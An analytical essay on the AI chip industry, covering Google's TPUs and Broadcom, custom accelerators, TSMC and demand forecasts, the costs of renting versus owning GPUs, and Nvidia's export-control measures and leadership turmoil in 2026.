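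Sceptics warned early on that a chip so closely fitted to neural networks would go out of date when researchers invented new kinds. Jensen Huang still makes a version of this argument for the GPU. Jouppi and colleagues have a good answer, which is that the plan of Google's first training chip has lasted five generations with few changes, even though the networks have changed a great deal. Simple layered networks made up 61% of Google's AI work in 2016. In 2026 transformers, the design behind today's language models, make up 74%, and nobody had published the transformer when Google settled the plan. The plan still suits the new networks because they also consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Jouppi and colleagues are judging their own employer's chip, but Google has trained its Gemini models on TPUs, which is strong evidence for their case.

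In April 2026 Google split its TPU line into one chip for training, the TPU 8t, and one for inference, the 8i, according to TechInsights' *Google Cloud Next ’26* (2026). Jon Y had thought this kind of specialisation possible for anyone with a large enough use for it.

### Broadcom's part

Google develops the TPU with Broadcom. Google decides how the chip works and designs much of the logic. Broadcom has traditionally turned that design into a physical layout that TSMC can manufacture, supplied the fast circuits that carry data on and off the chip, and managed packaging and production. Google has taken over more of the work as its team has grown. A company that needs one or two such chips a year can save money by hiring specialists who do the same job for others.

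In Jon Y's account in *The $600 Billion AI Chip Giant*, luck played a large part in how Broadcom came to have these specialists. The company, then called Avago, got half its revenue from mobile phone parts and wanted another business. In December 2013 it agreed to buy LSI, a maker of data-centre chips, for $6.6 billion. It sold LSI's flash-memory business for $450 million and its network-chip unit for $650 million to pay down debt, but kept a small division that helped customers produce their own chips. According to Deciphr AI's summary of the video, the TPU brought Broadcom $50 million in 2016 and an estimated $750 million by 2020, and SemiAnalysis projected $8.5 billion for 2024.

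Jon Y calls Broadcom "a publicly traded private equity fund masquerading as a semiconductor company". He means it buys firms with a strong position in a niche, cuts whatever doesn't support that position, repays the debt and buys again. He concludes that one of these niches "stumbled into the heart of the AI boom".

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Broadcom’s Google TPU Revenue Explosion, Networking Boom, VMWare Integration*, ranked Broadcom second among AI chip companies by revenue a year before Jon Y did. The ranking still looks right by that measure. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August 2026, more than three times that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter was over six times as large. About 73% of Broadcom's figure came from custom accelerators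 and the rest from networking. Epoch AI, which counts chips by designer, puts Google second instead, though the two rankings largely count the same TPUs.

### Who buys custom chips now

For years Google kept most TPUs for itself and rented out the rest through its cloud. It now has very large outside users. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Anthropic committed in October 2025 to using up to a million TPUs, and in February 2026 Meta was negotiating a deal worth billions of dollars. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029 (*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, 2026). In the break-even example, a million chips would cover the development cost twenty times over, so each large outside customer helps Google pay for the next TPU.

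Other large companies have followed. Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia, and Meta announced four new chips in March 2026. Amazon is further along than Microsoft in selling to outside customers, according to analysts cited in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeno, in the summer of 2026.

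Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Jalapeno runs frontier models at half the cost of a GPU, and that a chip developed for one company's models "will outperform any GPU" (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Tan, whose company sells the chips, was stating the thesis of *The Coming AI Chip Boom* in its strongest form. He was comparing Jalapeno with Nvidia's Blackwell generation on OpenAI's own work. He claimed only that it was comparable to the newer Vera Rubin.

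His forecast of $350 billion in AI chip sales in two years is more telling, because customers have to back it with orders. Nvidia is still well ahead. By late 2025 its chips supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate, although they made up only about half of the units sold.

AMD, by contrast, sells GPUs to anyone. Patel and colleagues complained that most discussion of Nvidia's competition in 2023 was about AMD, even though they expected only Nvidia and Broadcom to earn at least $1 billion that year from chips that run large language models. AMD's MI300X, which came out that December, had an advantage in memory, which Jon Y said mattered. With 192 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes a second, it would read the 70-gigabyte model in 13 milliseconds and have room for about 186 of the conversations in the example, compared with 15 on the H100.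 Even so, AMD's share is still small. Unlike Google, which could choose to use its own chips, AMD has to win over many customers whose code depends on CUDA.

The boom that Jon Y wrote about in 2022 arrived, but companies that already had a use for millions of chips got most of it. Among the start-ups, Groq's technology and staff went to Nvidia, and Cerebras relies heavily on OpenAI. Etched is making a chip that runs only transformers. Hashrate Index calls this the most extreme bet of the three, since it fails if the industry moves to another kind of network before Etched has sold enough chips. Google's TPU survived such a change because it was less specialised.

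## Who pays for AI chips and who controls them

Jon Y told start-ups that they need a use big enough to cover a chip's fixed costs, and he reasons similarly about chip factories. "The only thing the semiconductor industry wants is money," he told Hear This Idea in August 2023. He said TSMC, Samsung and Intel would "move heaven and earth" for the next 10 to 20 years if the money was there. He thought even Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, depended partly on economics, because each new process node needs a large customer to pay for it. Intel used to pay for new nodes out of its own processor sales. Apple had since taken over that role at TSMC, and the industry worried that Apple would one day decide its chips were good enough.

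### Demand

Jon Y doubted that AI demand was secure. TSMC had told investors it didn't know whether its AI revenue was locked in, and he remembered the company saying the same about orders from Bitcoin miners. When the hosts asked about artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn any intellectual task a person can do, he said he didn't spend his time on it and that the term was a moving goalpost. He said people at TSMC care about getting this year's chip out.

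Ignoring AGI is a sensible way to think about next year's factory output, but it gave Jon Y little reason to expect demand to grow as much as it did. He thought people would stop talking about a GPU shortage once TSMC had time to make more. TSMC did make more, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue is now more than eight times what it was then, but demand grew even faster and chips are still scarce. Dylan Patel, who expected models to keep improving quickly, made a more accurate forecast in 2024.

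But Jon Y was right about the mood at TSMC. In January 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors he was nervous about AI demand. He had questioned cloud companies about it before planning $52–56 billion of capital spending for the year.

In 2023 Jon Y said that high-performance computing brought in about 7% of TSMC's revenue, compared with around 20% from Apple. The 7% figure is too low. TSMC's high-performance computing category, which includes ordinary PC and server processors, made up 44% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2023. He was probably thinking of a narrower category, such as processors for AI servers, which TSMC said in July 2023 made up about 6% of its revenue.

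So he got the number nearly right but mislabeled it, which matters because he used it to argue that TSMC had plenty of room to make more AI chips. By turning away every other customer, TSMC could in principle have raised its AI output almost seventeenfold from a 6% share, but could have little more than doubled it from a 44% share.

### The signal he was waiting for

The hosts asked Jon Y what would change his mind about how fast AI would progress. He said he would take notice if an AI company became the exclusive launch customer for a new TSMC node. Apple and Huawei had once shared that role, and Apple had held it alone since TSMC lost Huawei. He wondered why Nvidia had not become one of TSMC's biggest customers alongside Apple, and took this as a sign that AI was still a smaller business than the iPhone.

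Nvidia has not met his test so far. TSMC began volume production on N2 in late 2025. According to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, uses TSMC's older 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes and began shipping in volume in the quarter that ended in October 2026. AMD announced an early N2 chip in April 2025, but it was a server CPU, and AMD did not have exclusive use of N2.

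It was a poor test, however, because accelerators are badly suited to a new node. A factory's defects fall more or less at random across the wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. A simple estimate is

share of good chips = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

If a new process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 82% of 1-square-centimetre phone chips would work, but only 20% of 8-square-centimetre accelerator chips. If the factory later cut defects to 0.05, those shares would rise to 95% and 67%. Designers can make some faulty accelerators usable by switching off the damaged cores, but Nvidia still has a good reason to let Apple use a new process first.

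Nvidia's payments to TSMC are a better guide. At a gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia's $115.8 billion of revenue last quarter cost it about $29 billion to produce. Much of that goes to memory makers and assemblers. If only a third goes to TSMC, Nvidia pays it nearly $39 billion a year. TSMC's revenue in 2023 was about $69 billion, and Apple's share, which Jon Y puts at 20%, was about $14 billion. By this rough estimate, AI has already become the kind of customer he was looking for.

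Dylan Patel had predicted something similar in the conversation with Dwarkesh Patel. He said Apple had usually taken more than half of TSMC's newest node, and sometimes all of it, but did not need all the N2 capacity TSMC was building. If models kept improving, he thought AI could use 60–80% of TSMC's most advanced capacity by 2028.

### Is the boom real?

According to a machine-made summary, Jon Y's video *Is the AI Boom Real?*, from about early 2024, started with reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted as much as $7 trillion for chips and data centres. Jon Y compared AI's scaling laws, the finding that more data and computation give better models, to Moore's law. He said big technology companies were paying for the boom and could save money by designing their own chips, but that the spending would last only if ordinary people wanted the products.

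He also considered who would benefit from AI. A company that already sells a lot of ads, for example, can use AI to sell more. If that was AI's main use, it would mostly enrich those who were already rich, whereas the PC had created new fortunes, and he found that a little disappointing. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become enormous companies, which counts against his view, although both have relied on money and computing power from large, established tech companies.

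In the 2024 conversation, when Dylan Patel said that revenue didn't matter yet, Jon Y answered, "Revenue matters." He thought AI needed to become another opportunity the size of the smartphone, and that chip makers would have to be convinced in 2026 and 2027 that the money was there. He also said "this is all void" if OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, failed to impress people.

He cited the fibre-optic boom of the 1990s as a warning. Investors had poured money into optical technology because they expected the boom to continue. It ended in 2002 or 2003, and he said the field had not revived since. He thought a bust could stall AI for another two decades and that the chief executives who had bet on AI would lose their jobs.

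Patel answered that the revenue of 2025 and 2026 had to justify only what companies had spent in 2023 and early 2024, because they build a data centre, train a model and release it before they collect any revenue. He also compared the big technology companies to Pascal, who argued that it was safer to believe in God than to risk being wrong. By the same reasoning, wasting money on AI was safer for them than spending too little and perhaps losing the whole business.

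Events so far have favored Patel's side of the argument. Spending kept rising after GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and disappointed many users. Patel had also said that OpenAI would soon raise $50–100 billion, and Jon Y replied, "Are you kidding me?" OpenAI announced a $110 billion round in February 2026, about a year later than Patel expected. Tom's Hardware puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025, and the 2026 plans that Fortune reported in October add up to as much as $740 billion. Consumer demand has also appeared, with OpenAI reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

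Jon Y's basic point still holds, because none of these figures is evidence that AI earns back its cost. Nvidia's sales are now far larger than the iPhone's, but its customers still have to recover that money from their own customers. In 2024, Patel was reassured that very profitable companies were paying for the boom without much debt. By October 2026, according to The Next Web, the buildout had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer brought in enough cash to cover their investment.

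Jon Y returned to the question in *How Big and How Soon?*, a TaiwanPlus television segment on whether AI will end like the dot-com bubble.

### When the seller pays the buyer

Meta has been selling new shares, and Nvidia is one of the buyers. Meta also agreed to install more of Nvidia's next-generation systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026). Nvidia had already invested $30 billion in OpenAI's February funding round.

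If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a customer that spends all of it on Nvidia's systems, Nvidia gets the $10 billion back as revenue. At its current margin, the systems cost about $2.5 billion to make, so Nvidia has in effect paid $2.5 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. That is an excellent deal if the customer does well, but if the customer fails, Nvidia loses both the value of the shares and the customer's future orders.

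In the boom that Jon Y used as his warning, Lucent and other equipment makers similarly lent telephone companies the money to buy their equipment, and lost a lot of it when those companies went bankrupt. He did not draw that parallel with Nvidia in 2024.

Nvidia's $3 billion is about 2% of what Meta plans to spend this year, so Meta would have bought many accelerators without it. The risk is larger with young companies that depend on new investment to pay for their chips.

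### Renting and owning

Jon Y advises large AI companies to own their hardware to avoid paying Amazon's margin, but this advice holds only if they keep the chips busy for long enough. Suppose an H100, with its share of the server, network and building, costs $50,000 and lasts four years, or 35,040 hours. Interest at 8% on an average balance of half the price adds $8,000 over that time. Patel put an H100's power use at 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and everything else, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 10 cents an hour.

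($50,000 + $8,000) ÷ 35,040 hours + $0.10 ≈ $1.76 an hour

If the same chip rents for $2.15, the owner saves about 39 cents an hour. With 100,000 GPUs running all the time, that is about $340 million a year. But the owner pays for the hardware even when it is idle, unlike someone who rents by the hour. On these figures, owning is cheaper only if the chips are busy more than about 81% of the time, which a large AI developer can manage but a university laboratory usually can't.

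The chip's lifetime matters just as much. If it is worth running for only three years, owning it costs about $2.24 an hour and renting is cheaper. *Is the AI Boom Real?* touches on this problem, noting that Nvidia brings out new products quickly to stay ahead of its rivals and that customers who have just bought the old ones may not be pleased.

Scarcity has protected chip owners so far. According to Tunguz's *How Large is the AI Circle?*, a B200, from the generation after the H100, cost $4.50 an hour in 2026 on the spot market, where customers rent without a long contract. A B200 does a little over twice as much work as an H100, so the same amount of work cost only slightly less than $2.15. The $4.50 figure comes from one investor, and prices vary a lot between providers.

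### Who could withhold computing power

Jon Y's clearest remark about the control of computing power concerned China. Dylan Patel had suggested that if Xi Jinping believed in scaling laws, he should put all the country's accelerators in one place. Jon Y replied that so large a project would attract attention, and that an enemy might slip in a computer worm to disable GPUs during a big training run. He added that the government would put a bureaucrat in charge who would be thinking about politics, and that the result would be "a single point of failure."

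He was not talking about Nvidia or TSMC, but the industry he describes has several such points, and one of them mattered in a case he covers. In 2020, American rules barred TSMC from using American technology to make Huawei's chips, so TSMC lost a large customer it had strong commercial reasons to keep. The United States could cut Huawei off without owning TSMC's factories because those factories needed American machines and software.

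That case suggests that a supplier with the power to refuse customers does not necessarily want to use it. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so it could stop nearly every accelerator maker. But Jon Y says TSMC likes having a variety of customers, and that they are its greatest asset because they pay it to learn. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. If memory is the main bottleneck, as he argues, these three could hold back any accelerator maker. In practice they compete with each other and sell to whoever pays most.

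Hyperscalers have a stronger motive to refuse, because some of them compete with their own tenants. For example, Anthropic trains models on Google's TPUs, while Google sells Gemini. A hyperscaler that designs its own chips depends less on Nvidia but still needs TSMC and the memory makers.

Nvidia can also delay rivals by buying what they need. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals worth billions of dollars with six suppliers, covering nearly every stage of production through 2028. The suppliers include companies that package and test chips and makers of substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of the computer. In November Nvidia added more suppliers. The deals should increase total supply, which fits Jon Y's view that the industry builds what someone pays for, but the deals also give Nvidia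 first claim on much of the new capacity.

### Nvidia and Washington in late 2026

Export controls have led Nvidia to act somewhat like an inspector of its own customers. A Chinese company that can't import an advanced GPU may still be able to smuggle one in, or rent one in another country. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, was helping Chinese companies get around the rules. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

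A year later Nvidia was tightening its terms. It reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them show American auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said it was applying the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide. Those rules are aimed at Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

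The checks cover only a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, while Patel estimated in 2024 that Nvidia had made close to 6 million of the Hopper generation alone in two years. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't stop it from working. Nvidia said in 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switch, so a customer that Nvidia cuts off can keep using its existing chips and falls behind only gradually, as others install newer ones.

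Washington's influence also extended to who ran Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, ran the company for the eleven days he was away, too short a time to show how well Nvidia can manage without him. On 22 November President Trump publicly called for Huang's return (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The next day the board voted unanimously to bring him back.

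Nvidia said that its board had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident on that basis that his return as chief executive posed no national security risk. Independent directors are still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted him, and a new board committee oversees export controls. The board was plainly not free to ignore the government, since it sought the government's reassurance before filling the job, but this doesn't prove that the government chose him.

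Huang was due to answer questions about export controls before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Days earlier, Nvidia had said it was confident that Congress and the administration would set appropriate limits on the types and number of chips it may export to "countries of concern".
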